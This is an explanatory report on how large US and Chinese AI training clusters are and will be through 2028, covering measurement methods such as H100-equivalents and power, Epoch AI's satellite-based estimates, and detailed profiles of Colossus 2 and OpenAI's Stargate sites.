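# How large US and Chinese AI training clusters will be through 2028

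## How the size of a training cluster is measured

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized computers that train and run AI models. To train a model, a developer adjusts billions of internal numbers using a vast amount of text and other data. The most advanced models require so much arithmetic that tens or hundreds of thousands of chips have to work together for weeks or months. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the computation used to train these models has grown about fivefold a year. Data centers have grown to keep up with that demand.

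Most of the large training clusters are in the United States. The biggest, SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.2 gigawatts of power for its computers, which is more than the city of Seattle uses on average. Chinese companies have so far built smaller clusters with fewer advanced chips, partly because the US government restricts what Nvidia, the leading chip maker, can sell them. Companies in both countries have announced much larger sites for 2027 and 2028. These plans are hard to compare because some companies announce power in gigawatts and others announce the number of chips, and either figure may describe a cluster that is already running or a site where construction hasn't started.

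Much of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps an open database of large AI data centers.

### Chips, sites, clusters and runs

A training cluster is built from AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. Nvidia sells most of them, under the name GPU. Google and Amazon design their own (the TPU and Trainium), and Huawei makes a line called Ascend. The chips are installed in servers, which are stacked in racks. One standard Nvidia rack, the NVL72, holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two meters tall, and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center.

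A site is a campus. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they are close together, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, and have the same hardware owner or operator, even if they don't share a network. A training cluster is a set of chips connected fast enough to train one model together, and it may fill a whole site or one hall of it. A training run is the computation that produces one model. Its size is the total number of floating-point operations (usually written FLOP), while the size of a site or cluster is a rate, in operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

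### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count of them means little. The common fix is to express each one as a number of Nvidia H100s, the chip on which much of the industry trained its models in 2023 and 2024. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

H100-equivalents (H100e) = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

The divisor is the H100's peak speed. Eight-bit arithmetic is fast but imprecise because it stores each number in only eight binary digits. As far as Epoch AI can tell, most of the largest training runs now use it.

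For example, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's chairmen, said in the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that the company's Ascend 950DT training chip has a speed of 1 PFLOPS, or 10¹⁵ operations per second, in 8-bit arithmetic. Dividing that by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵ gives 0.505, so one Ascend 950DT counts as about half an H100, and 100,000 of them count as roughly 50,000 H100e.

Two industry habits can each throw this division off by a factor of two. First, Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at 3.958 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Large training runs do not use that mode, so Epoch AI halves the figure. Without that correction, the Ascend would be rated at a quarter of an H100 instead of half. Second, Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200 GPUs, but trade sources that write of 50,000 GB200s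 usually mean 50,000 GPUs, not 100,000.

An exchange rate between Chinese and American chips is hard to interpret unless the number format is stated. Huawei's older Ascend 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point mode, but the newer 950 series does. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* equates 16,000 of the 910C with 5,000 to 5,500 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs (the generation after the H100) in what it calls full precision, or about three Huawei chips per Blackwell GPU. For the 950 series, it gives 4.5 to 5.1 Huawei chips per Blackwell GPU. The second rate is higher even though the 950 series is not worse than the 910C, apparently because that rate compares 8-bit speeds, at which Blackwell does especially well.

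ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which also uses H100e, warns that operations per second alone give an incomplete picture. A chip that has to wait for its memory or network does less work than its data sheet specifies, but its H100e count stays the same. H100e is best read as a measure of how much arithmetic the chips could do under ideal conditions.

### IT power and facility power

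The other measure of cluster size is electrical power, which companies and utilities quote most often. A data center has several power figures, depending on which equipment is counted. Epoch AI has calculated typical ratios between them for a site full of Nvidia's GB200 systems. The servers draw 1.53 times as much power as their GPUs, since they also contain ordinary processors and networking parts. All the computing equipment together, including the switches between servers, draws 1.14 times as much as the servers, and this total is called IT power. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses raise it by another factor of 1.4 to give facility power, which is therefore 2.44 times the power of the GPUs.

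If a "one-gigawatt" campus of this kind is measured by facility power, it has about 714 megawatts for IT equipment, of which about 410 reach the GPUs. The ratio of facility power to IT power varies by owner. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, which run efficient buildings, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence for the site.

Both figures describe capacity, the most power the site could draw. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because machines sit idle or go down for maintenance.

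### How Epoch AI estimates a site

Few companies publish what they have installed. Epoch AI reconstructs it, mostly from things that are hard to hide.

Researchers first locate a data center, mostly through news stories, company announcements, social media posts and commercial databases. Sometimes these sources give only a county. For example, after press reports placed Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Large AI data centers differ from warehouses in having rows of cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation.

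Cooling matters most for the estimate. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and at 100 kilowatts a rack the equipment that expels the heat has to stand outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it. The researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial cooling products, converts those features into a cooling capacity for each unit. Then:

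IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead term accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, the images showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in the building's permit converts to almost exactly the same number.

Another source is the air quality permit that data centers in the United States generally need for their diesel generators. The application lists the number and size of the generators. Owners often install enough backup to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity is a fair guide to peak power. Epoch AI cautions that this holds less and less at the very largest sites, some of which install much less backup than the whole site would need.

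If the owner has disclosed the number and type of chips, IT power can be calculated more reliably, without counting fans, by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip and then by 1.14. Most owners have not disclosed this, so the researchers estimate the number of chips from IT power instead. They look up which chips the company was buying about a quarter before the building opened, assume the building holds those, and divide its IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment. The H100e figure for most sites therefore depends on both an estimate of IT power and a guess about the type of chip.

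Wherever possible, the researchers compare several estimates. For the Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, they had six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. They have also made mistakes. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooling unit for another, so their model first gave an absurdly high 1.5 gigawatts for a single building.

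### How far to trust the estimates

Epoch AI expects an IT power estimate to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For an estimate of 1,000 megawatts, the true figure would be between about 710 and 1,400 megawatts in four cases out of five. The cooling model could in principle be off by a factor of two, because a cooling unit's capacity depends on how fast its fans turn, as TechSpot reported. Its results have been between 77 and 118 percent of the available reference values, but the researchers tuned the model on those same values, so the wider 1.4 margin is more appropriate.

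An error of this size can change the ranking of the largest sites. In late November 2026, the two sites with the most IT power were about 20 percent apart, so cooling equipment alone could not establish which was bigger. The error matters much less when one site is several times the size of another, as when comparing a leading American site with a leading Chinese one.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts of facility power. On December 3, Epoch estimated that it had found 46 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity (90 percent interval, 30 to 79 percent), up from 26 percent at the end of March. Much of that rise came from finding capacity that already existed, so growth in the database's total is a poor measure of growth in world capacity.

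The missing half consists largely of smaller sites, which matter for a country's total but not for the size of its biggest cluster. Epoch AI believes it has most of the record-holders since 2024, but says it could have missed a large one outside the United States. China is the obvious concern because public permits are mostly an American resource. Without them, researchers can see what has been built but know much less about what will be built next. The method also fails for some buildings in any country. Amazon's standard design, for example, holds tens of thousands of chips and shows no obvious cooling fans from above.

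Outsiders can examine only part of how cluster size is measured. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method does not explain how to analyze satellite images. The main alternative, a model by the research firm SemiAnalysis, is a commercial product that the public cannot inspect.

### How fast the record has grown

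The record site is the site with the most capacity in operation at a given date. The record rose from about 80,000 H100e in August 2024 to about 760,000 by the end of May 2026. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the ten records in that period and found growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. When Epoch AI randomly shifted the dates and sizes to mimic errors in its data, the rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. Extended to late November 2026, the curve gives between 1.4 and 1.5 million H100e, which is consistent with the estimate of 1.475 million for Colossus 2 at that date.

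IT power has grown more slowly. The record rose from 237 megawatts in August 2024 to 946 megawatts in June 2026. Epoch AI calculated that it grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, doubling every ten months, with a 90 percent interval of eight to 13 months. That estimate is based on only six records, three of them set by Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana.

The two rates differ because chips keep getting more efficient. If computing capacity grows 3.3 times in a year and power 2.3 times, computing capacity per megawatt grows about 1.4 times. This matches Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. The gap also predates the current boom. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months from 2019 to early 2025, while their power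 needs doubled about every year. It measured performance in 16-bit arithmetic, so its rates are not exactly comparable with the newer ones.

Ranking clusters by power can give a different order from ranking them by computing capacity. In late November 2026, the New Carlisle campus, which runs Amazon's own chips, had more IT power than Stargate Abilene (1,037 megawatts against 824) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100e against about 1,019,000). Abilene had over 50% more computing capacity per megawatt. The difference is larger still between American and Chinese sites, because Huawei's chips need more electricity for the same work. A Chinese site with half the power of an American one has well under half the computing capacity.

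It is unclear whether the power trend will last. The three sites that Epoch AI expects to set records in 2028 have about half the power that the trend predicts. With the projected sites included in the fit, growth after 2026 slows to a doubling about every 20 months. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a real slowdown because it depends on five sites that are not yet complete.

### Why a site is not a training run

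A site with a million H100e could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations in 90 days at full speed, some thirty times the estimate for Grok 4, though no developer would reach that total in practice.

Companies also use the chips at these sites to answer users' questions, run experiments and serve outside customers. Epoch AI lists three users of Colossus 2: SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The buildings on a campus may not share a network fast enough for a single training run, and even where they do, the owner may prefer several medium-sized runs to one huge one. Chips in a real run also fall short of their peak speed, because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Grok 4 trained on about 100,000 H100e, which could have finished the job in 29 days at the peak 8-bit rate, but actual runs take longer.

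A site's capacity limits the size of any training run confined to it, though outsiders rarely know how close a developer comes to that limit. A developer can in principle exceed it by linking several sites, but this is still uncommon, and engineers have demonstrated it only at scales well below the largest runs.

### Operating, under construction, announced

A single campus can be all three at once, and Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good example. The log in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows how much evidence it takes to call a building operational. In March 2026 Building 4 had its cooling towers, but a crane still hung over it and no water vapor rose from the towers, so the researchers did not count it. In May they did. Cars stood outside, and the fans left colored smears in the images. (A satellite camera records each color a moment apart, so a turning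 blade appears in slightly different places.)

Building 2 was structurally complete by June but still needed servers, and the researchers allowed three more months after a local government notice in September to install them. Building 6 was still under construction in August, and the researchers estimate that it will open in February 2028. Their projection excludes an unconfirmed second phase, which one report puts at up to 50 buildings in all.

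Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) separates the IT power a site can draw today from what it should reach when complete, and includes planned sites only if construction has begun and completion is a serious prospect. Company announcements follow no such rule. A "gigawatt campus" in a press release often refers to the facility power of the finished site, and the completion date may slip. Plans can also shrink. Epoch AI notes that the developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight project in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four.

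A building counted as "operating" can have power and cooling but still have empty racks. It is reasonable to assume that the racks are full at most American sites. For Horinger, Epoch AI multiplies the buildings' capacity by about 0.76, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district.

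## Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site at the end of 2026

Colossus 2 is on the southern edge of Memphis, Tennessee, and extends into Southaven, Mississippi. In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1.475 million H100e, making it the largest known site by both measures. A chart Epoch AI dated November 6 had put it at 946 megawatts, second by power to Amazon's New Carlisle campus. SpaceXAI is very unlikely to have installed 300 megawatts in three weeks, so most of the increase probably comes from Epoch AI updating its estimate to include earlier construction.

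xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to develop the chatbot Grok, built the first Colossus. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and turned it into an AI division called SpaceXAI, which some recent reports call SpaceXSI. SpaceX then went public, which required it to file a prospectus with US regulators. The prospectus gives chip counts and power figures for Colossus 2, information that most owners keep private.

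### From 100,000 H100e to 1.5 million

xAI built Colossus 1 in southwest Memphis in 122 days and doubled it in another 92, according to Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!* Epoch AI credits the site with 100,000 H100e in September 2024, then the world record, and 200,000 the following February. These were H100s and H200s, a variant that counts as one H100e. xAI later added about 30,000 GB200s from Nvidia's next generation, by the count in Robonomics' *SpaceX*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now gives a total of 276,000 H100e and 340 megawatts of IT power, so each of the newer chips is worth about 2.5 H100s.

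Colossus 2 uses only the newer generation. xAI began the project on March 7, 2025, when it bought a warehouse of nearly a million square feet, according to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*. By early September workers had installed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of equipment, and by mid-October the first 110,000 chips were running. The table combines the stages in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, last updated in August 2026, with the late-November figures.

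| Date | Nvidia GPUs installed | Capacity (H100e) | IT power (MW) | Estimated capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 278,000 | 239 | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 556,000 | 490 | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | 1,112,000 | 946 | $35.8 billion |
| Late November 2026 | not given | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | not given |
| Early 2027 (projected) | not given | 1,824,000 | 1,531 | $58.0 billion |

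The figures through June are better supported than most such estimates because they start from SpaceX's prospectus. SpaceX disclosed a first cluster of 110,000 GB200s with 210 megawatts of "compute power", a second of 110,000 GB300s with 220 megawatts, and a next phase of at least 220,000 more GB300s with over 400 megawatts. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the servers alone. The three figures total 830 megawatts, and multiplying by 1.14 to include the rest of the computing equipment gives 946 megawatts.

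Two checks gave results close to that number. The cooling equipment visible in June could support about 850 megawatts of IT power, and the gas turbines about 900. The last phase is the least certain part of the estimate. SpaceX described it as a future expansion, but Epoch AI inferred from the images that the company had finished it by mid-June.

The November figure is about 363,000 H100e higher than the June one, just over half of the expansion Epoch AI expected by early 2027. It is close to the 1.4 million H100e that Epoch AI had forecast for 2026 a year earlier in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

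### Power without waiting for the grid

The local grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's schedule. A new high-voltage connection or conventional power station usually takes years, and the delay is expensive. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt (cited in Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*). At that rate, a one-gigawatt site that opens a year late would lose $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue.

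Colossus 1 had a 150-megawatt grid substation and 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries, according to Energy Central, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* describes gas turbines still running there in 2025. For Colossus 2, xAI made turbines the main source of power. It placed them in Southaven, Mississippi, a short distance from the Memphis warehouse, and sent the electricity across the state line. Epoch AI suggests that xAI chose Mississippi to get faster approval. The state had determined that portable equipment could run for up to a year without an air permit, and many of the turbines were portable.

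Satellite images show that the power supply and the chips were added at nearly the same pace. In early September 2025, several turbines at the Southaven plant were not fully connected. They appeared to be connected in an image from October 19, which Epoch AI uses to date the first cluster.

By July 2026 the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, according to Gaffney, as much as some of the largest power stations in Mississippi. With Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.4 for cooling and losses, the site's peak demand in June would have been about 1,320 megawatts, so the plant had roughly a third more capacity than the site could use. A plant with little grid supply behind it needs such a margin because turbines break down and need servicing.

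This method has made the company unusually fast. Michael Thomas, who runs Cleanview, said in Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025* that xAI was bringing power online faster than anyone else in the industry. SpaceX intends to keep using the method. Its prospectus includes plans to buy $2.8 billion of gas turbines over three years, including $2 billion of mobile turbines, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*.

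Canary Media counted 720 Tesla Megapack batteries, each the size of a shipping container, in a July satellite image (*xAI has quietly built a massive battery*). Neither Tesla nor SpaceXAI has confirmed the number. According to Novaknown's *AI's Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026), the batteries can charge when grid demand is low and power the campus for four hours when the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, tells large customers to cut back. A utility can more easily connect a large customer that is willing to disconnect at peak times.

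The battery installation has since grown. In November, SemiAnalysis's *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) put the batteries being installed at 5.9 gigawatt-hours. Discharged over four hours, they would supply almost 1.5 gigawatts, roughly what the whole site would draw in ordinary operation.

Colossus 2 is only now getting its large grid connection. In August, SpaceXAI asked TVA to supply more electricity directly to the campus (Hardiman, *SpaceXAI asks for more power*). On November 29, Musk announced on X that the company was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA at 500 kilovolts, which would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". For comparison, all of Memphis peaks at around two gigawatts (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*).

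TVA has not confirmed Musk's figure of one gigawatt, though the connection itself seems real. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reported that the utility had not given a capacity or a date, and that its last documented approval for the site was for more than 100 megawatts. A day later, The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported that the connection was official and that TVA did not expect it to affect rates or power supply in Memphis.

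### The dispute over the turbines

In April 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP sued, arguing that xAI was operating a power plant without a permit. The suit then concerned nearly 30 turbines, but by July Mississippi regulators had counted 69 temporary ones, more than double the number xAI had acknowledged. The US Environmental Protection Agency had already found that xAI was running turbines in violation of federal law, according to The Decoder.

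The company had relied on Mississippi's one-year exemption. In June the Justice Department moved to intervene on the company's side and asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that cutting off the power to Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn declaration that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. The Pentagon had a contract with the company worth up to $200 million.

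SpaceXAI later agreed to remove the 69 temporary turbines, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI построит четвёртый ЦОД в Мемфисе и избавится от «нелегальных» газовых турбин* (2026), a Russian report whose headline adds that the company will replace them with the same kind of turbine. Mississippi has issued a permit for 41 turbines. Much of the change is therefore to the plant's legal status, and it will keep burning gas in Southaven.

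Nearby residents also complain about noise, which Gaffney compares to a plane that takes off and never leaves. One couple's children told her it keeps them awake. The company built a $7 million sound wall, but it has done little to muffle the turbines. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Musk is now trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to settle the complaints and partly to house construction workers.

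The chips need power from the turbines, so losing turbines would limit the size of the cluster. SpaceX warned investors that court injunctions or revoked permits could harm its AI business. The TVA connection reduces that risk, but how much power it adds is uncertain. If the company removes the temporary turbines faster than it installs permitted ones, part of Musk's gigawatt will replace power the site already has instead of adding to it.

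### What is due in 2027

Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1,531 megawatts of IT power and 1.824 million H100e in the first quarter of 2027, when Building 3 is complete. The cooling is not yet certain. Three more arrays like those beside the first two buildings would bring total cooling capacity to about 1,390 megawatts, and the company would need mobile coolers for the rest.

SpaceXAI's own plans go much further. In early November, Musk announced two more data centers in Southaven, called Gun Range and Spam, which are due to open by the end of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues expect Gun Range to take about four months to build, and say that MiniHard, another new building in Memphis, took about five. They expect the Colossus 2 campus to add about two gigawatts in just under a year. SpaceX has raised its 2027 target for all its sites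 from 10 gigawatts to about 13. SemiAnalysis counts 3.6 gigawatts under construction, says it has identified more than nine, and considers the target possible.

Epoch AI published its projection in August, before Musk announced Gun Range and Spam, and it counts a project only once construction has started. SemiAnalysis looks further ahead and includes sites at earlier stages. Its gigawatt figures may also measure facility power, in which case the IT power would be lower. Epoch's projection of 1,531 megawatts is best treated as a cautious figure for buildings that already exist or are well under way. Musk's companies have built quickly in Memphis, so the site could well exceed that figure during 2027, but a target of 13 gigawatts is little guide to how many chips will be running at any one site.

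### Several companies on one site

Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 is the best documented of the three companies that use the site (SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic). In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, according to a passage of the prospectus quoted in Willison (2026). The full contract covers 325,000 GPUs, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, which has about 230,000 GPUs, leaving about 95,000 at Colossus 2. At 2.5 H100e each, that is about 240,000 H100e, or 16 percent of the site's late-November capacity.

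Google has also rented about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, at $920 million a month from October 2026. Epoch AI does not list Google as a user of Colossus 2, so the chips may be elsewhere, which would leave SpaceXAI and Cursor with about 1.24 million H100e at the site. If the chips are GB200s or GB300s in Memphis, they take up another 278,000 H100e, and SpaceXAI and Cursor would have about 960,000. That is slightly less than the 1,019,000 H100e at Stargate Abilene, where Epoch AI lists only OpenAI as a user.

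The two rental contracts bring SpaceXAI about $26 billion a year, more than half of what Epoch AI estimates both Colossus sites had cost by June. After the first three months, either side can end the Anthropic agreement on 90 days' notice, and Musk has called it a short-term deal. SpaceXAI could take those chips back for a larger training run within a few months, though it would lose the income.

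SpaceX's *S-1/A* prospectus describes the Memphis and Southaven data centers as part of a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". If the network does connect them that closely, SpaceXAI could in principle train one model on all the chips its customers are not using, though it also needs some of those chips to serve Grok's users.

Less is known about the training runs. xAI released Grok 4 before the first chips at Colossus 2 came online, so it did not train that model there. In May 2026 SpaceX wrote that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, which then had about 556,000 H100e. At peak speed, the full site could repeat Grok 4's training computation in a little over five days. A real run would be slower, and SpaceXAI may have used only part of the site. *Power & grid demand*, which draws on Epoch AI's data, still lists Grok 4 as the largest training run and has no entry for Grok 5.

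Cursor's largest run on that list, for its model Composer 2.5, took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. All of Colossus 2, running at peak speed, could do that much arithmetic in under four hours.

Many chips are now used by companies that don't own them, so ranking companies by the chips they own would credit SpaceXAI with capacity that Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) instead estimates how much computing power each developer uses, including what it rents.

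## Stargate Abilene and OpenAI's other planned sites

Stargate Abilene, an eight-building campus in west Texas, is the second-largest site by computing capacity. All of its roughly 1.02 million H100e serve OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

Abilene is the first campus of Stargate, a $500 billion program that President Trump announced in January 2025. OpenAI would operate the data centers, Oracle would supply the servers, and SoftBank of Japan and MGX of the United Arab Emirates would handle the investment. The partners planned to reach 10 gigawatts by the end of 2028, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US*. Abilene is the only Stargate campus known to be running.

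### Who owns, builds and uses Abilene

OpenAI owns neither the buildings nor the chips at Abilene. Lancium, a developer, owns the campus, and Oracle owns the chips. Crusoe, another developer, built the data centers on the campus and leases them to Oracle, which runs them for OpenAI, according to the *OpenAI* entry in Baxtel's data center directory.

When Crusoe launched the project in June 2024, it planned two buildings totaling a little over 200 megawatts. Oracle was to lease them and sublet them to Microsoft, which would use them to serve OpenAI. Construction Owners reported that the contract had probably moved to Stargate after the January announcement, and that Crusoe was adding six buildings.

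Crusoe, the investment firm Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure set up a $15 billion joint venture for the campus, according to Sacra, an investment research company. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the whole site, including Oracle's chips, at $31.2 billion. The campus gets its electricity from on-site gas turbines and the Texas grid, including local wind farms.

### Counting the buildings

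Crusoe has disclosed that each building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and has 103 megawatts of IT power. At about 2.5 H100e per GPU, that is 127,000 H100e per building. The estimate for the site therefore depends almost entirely on how many buildings are operating, which is easier to check than the capacity of a cooling unit.

| Date | Buildings working | Capacity (H100e) | IT power (MW) | Main evidence |
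|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 127,000 | 103 | Crusoe announcement, satellite image |
| December 2025 | 2 | 255,000 | 206 | State filing, satellite images |
| May 2026 | 4 | 509,000 | 412 | Satellite images, Oracle statement |
| September 2026 | 6 | 764,000 | 618 | Oracle earnings call |
| November 2026 | 8 | 1,019,000 | 824 | Extrapolation from earlier buildings |

Epoch AI checked the companies' announcements against overhead images. Crusoe declared the first phase, two buildings, live on September 30, 2025, but Epoch AI counted only the first building because trucks and construction equipment still stood beside the second. In March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished from above but had fewer parked cars than the first two. A month later, Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operational, which matched two buildings. Epoch AI estimated that Buildings 3 and 4 began operating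 in late May.

The best-supported figure is from September 10, when Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, to its customer. He gave no date for the other two.

Epoch AI inferred the November date from Building 3's progress. In March, Building 8 looked about as far along as Building 3 had the previous September, so Epoch AI assumed it would also open seven months later. This assumes Building 3 opened in April, but Epoch AI's timeline now dates its opening to late May. With eight months instead of seven, the last buildings would have opened in late November.

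If they are not yet running, Abilene has 764,000 H100e and falls from second place to fifth, just behind Amazon's New Carlisle campus, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta. The campus is also somewhat behind schedule. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected it to pass one gigawatt of facility power in July 2026, which would take seven buildings at 147 megawatts each. Only four were working that July.

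### The expansion that went to Microsoft

OpenAI and Oracle had planned to expand Abilene, and in September 2025 OpenAI described a potential 600 megawatts of added capacity near the campus. By March 2026 the two companies had dropped the expansion, and OpenAI decided to put the capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* cites reports that Nvidia and Meta were interested in taking over the expansion.

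On March 27, Crusoe announced that it would build two data centers and a power plant for Microsoft next to OpenAI's existing Abilene campus (Fortune, 2026). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts the new site at 900 megawatts of facility power.

Epoch AI projects that the site will have 672 megawatts of IT power and 1.48 million H100e. State filings suggest the first building will open in September 2027 and the second in November. Crusoe (2026) expects to energize the first one in mid-2027, which is compatible with those dates because a building gets power before all its chips are running. The newest satellite image in Epoch AI's entry, from January 2026, shows workers still clearing land.

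The expansion would have about 45 percent more computing capacity than the original campus while using less power, because Epoch AI assumes that Microsoft will install Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. The projection therefore depends on Rubin chips arriving on time as well as on construction. The change of tenant does not affect the US total, but it limits OpenAI's capacity at Abilene to about a million H100e.

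### What the 10 gigawatts consists of

OpenAI announced most of the other US sites in September 2025. Three sites with Oracle and the Abilene expansion were to provide over 5.5 gigawatts together, and two sites with SoftBank could reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months. About a month later, the partners added a campus in Michigan, which brought the planned total to more than 8 gigawatts, according to Reuters.

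These figures appear to mix IT power and facility power. Vantage, the developer in Shackelford County, Texas, quotes 1.4 gigawatts of IT power for its campus, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 gigawatts of facility power. The 1.2 gigawatts announced for Milam County, Texas, appears to be facility power, since Epoch AI estimates IT power there at 857 megawatts.

The table gives Epoch AI's projections for each site when complete.

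| Site | Status | IT power (MW) | Capacity (million H100e) | Projected completion | Newest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Operating | 824 | 1.02 | November 2026 | September 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Under construction | 1,400 | 3.62 | November 2028 | April 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Under construction | 1,750 | 5.10 | End of 2028 | October 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Under construction | 988 | 2.88 | End of 2028 | March 2026 |
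| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Under construction | 902 | 2.63 | End of 2028 | July 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | Under construction | 857 | 2.50 | End of 2028 | March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under construction, purpose unclear | 214 | 0.55 | March 2027 | August 2026 |
| Abu Dhabi, UAE | Under construction | 1,000 | 2.02 | January 2028 | November 2025 |

The seven US sites add up to 6.9 gigawatts of IT power, or roughly 9.5 gigawatts of facility power. If the program's 10-gigawatt target refers to facility power, it has found sites for nearly all of it. Abilene, the part now operating, is about 12 percent of the seven-site total by either measure.

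Four other sites with 4.5 gigawatts of IT power, 65 percent of the US total, have a projected completion date of December 31, 2028. Epoch AI chose cautious dates for them. For New Mexico and Milam County, it added a year to the date suggested by a permit or by earlier projects. For Michigan, it allowed for a one-year extension of the utility's deadline. Some buildings at these sites will probably open earlier, but Epoch AI gives 2027 dates for only 634 megawatts in the United States outside Abilene.

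The H100e figures also depend on a guess about which chips Oracle and SoftBank will install in 2028. For New Mexico, Epoch AI assumes about 2,900 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,240 at Abilene. With Abilene's chips, the New Mexico site would have about 2.2 million H100e instead of 5.1 million.

### The Oracle sites

Shackelford County has the most detailed schedule. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* lists ten buildings of 140 megawatts each. The first is due in August 2027 and two more by November, which would give the site 925,000 H100e at the end of that year. It would not pass Abilene until February 2028. The two campuses are 20 kilometers apart, and if OpenAI managed to link them, it could have about 1.9 million H100e for one training run by late 2027.

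Epoch AI earlier projected that the first building would be running in January 2027. The newer projection adds six months for installing and testing equipment to the February 2027 construction date in the state filing. Vantage's late 2026 target was only for handing the building to the tenant. The campus will generate its own electricity from gas and has no public plan to connect to the grid. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* lists 2.58 gigawatts of generating capacity for 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment.

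The New Mexico campus, also called Project Jupiter, is the largest Stargate site and the third-largest planned site in Epoch AI's database. It will have four main buildings, powered by up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells. In April 2026 Cleanview reported that no vertical construction had started. By June, satellite images showed structural work, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. In October the contractors placed the last beam in the frame of the first building, which covers 855,000 square feet.

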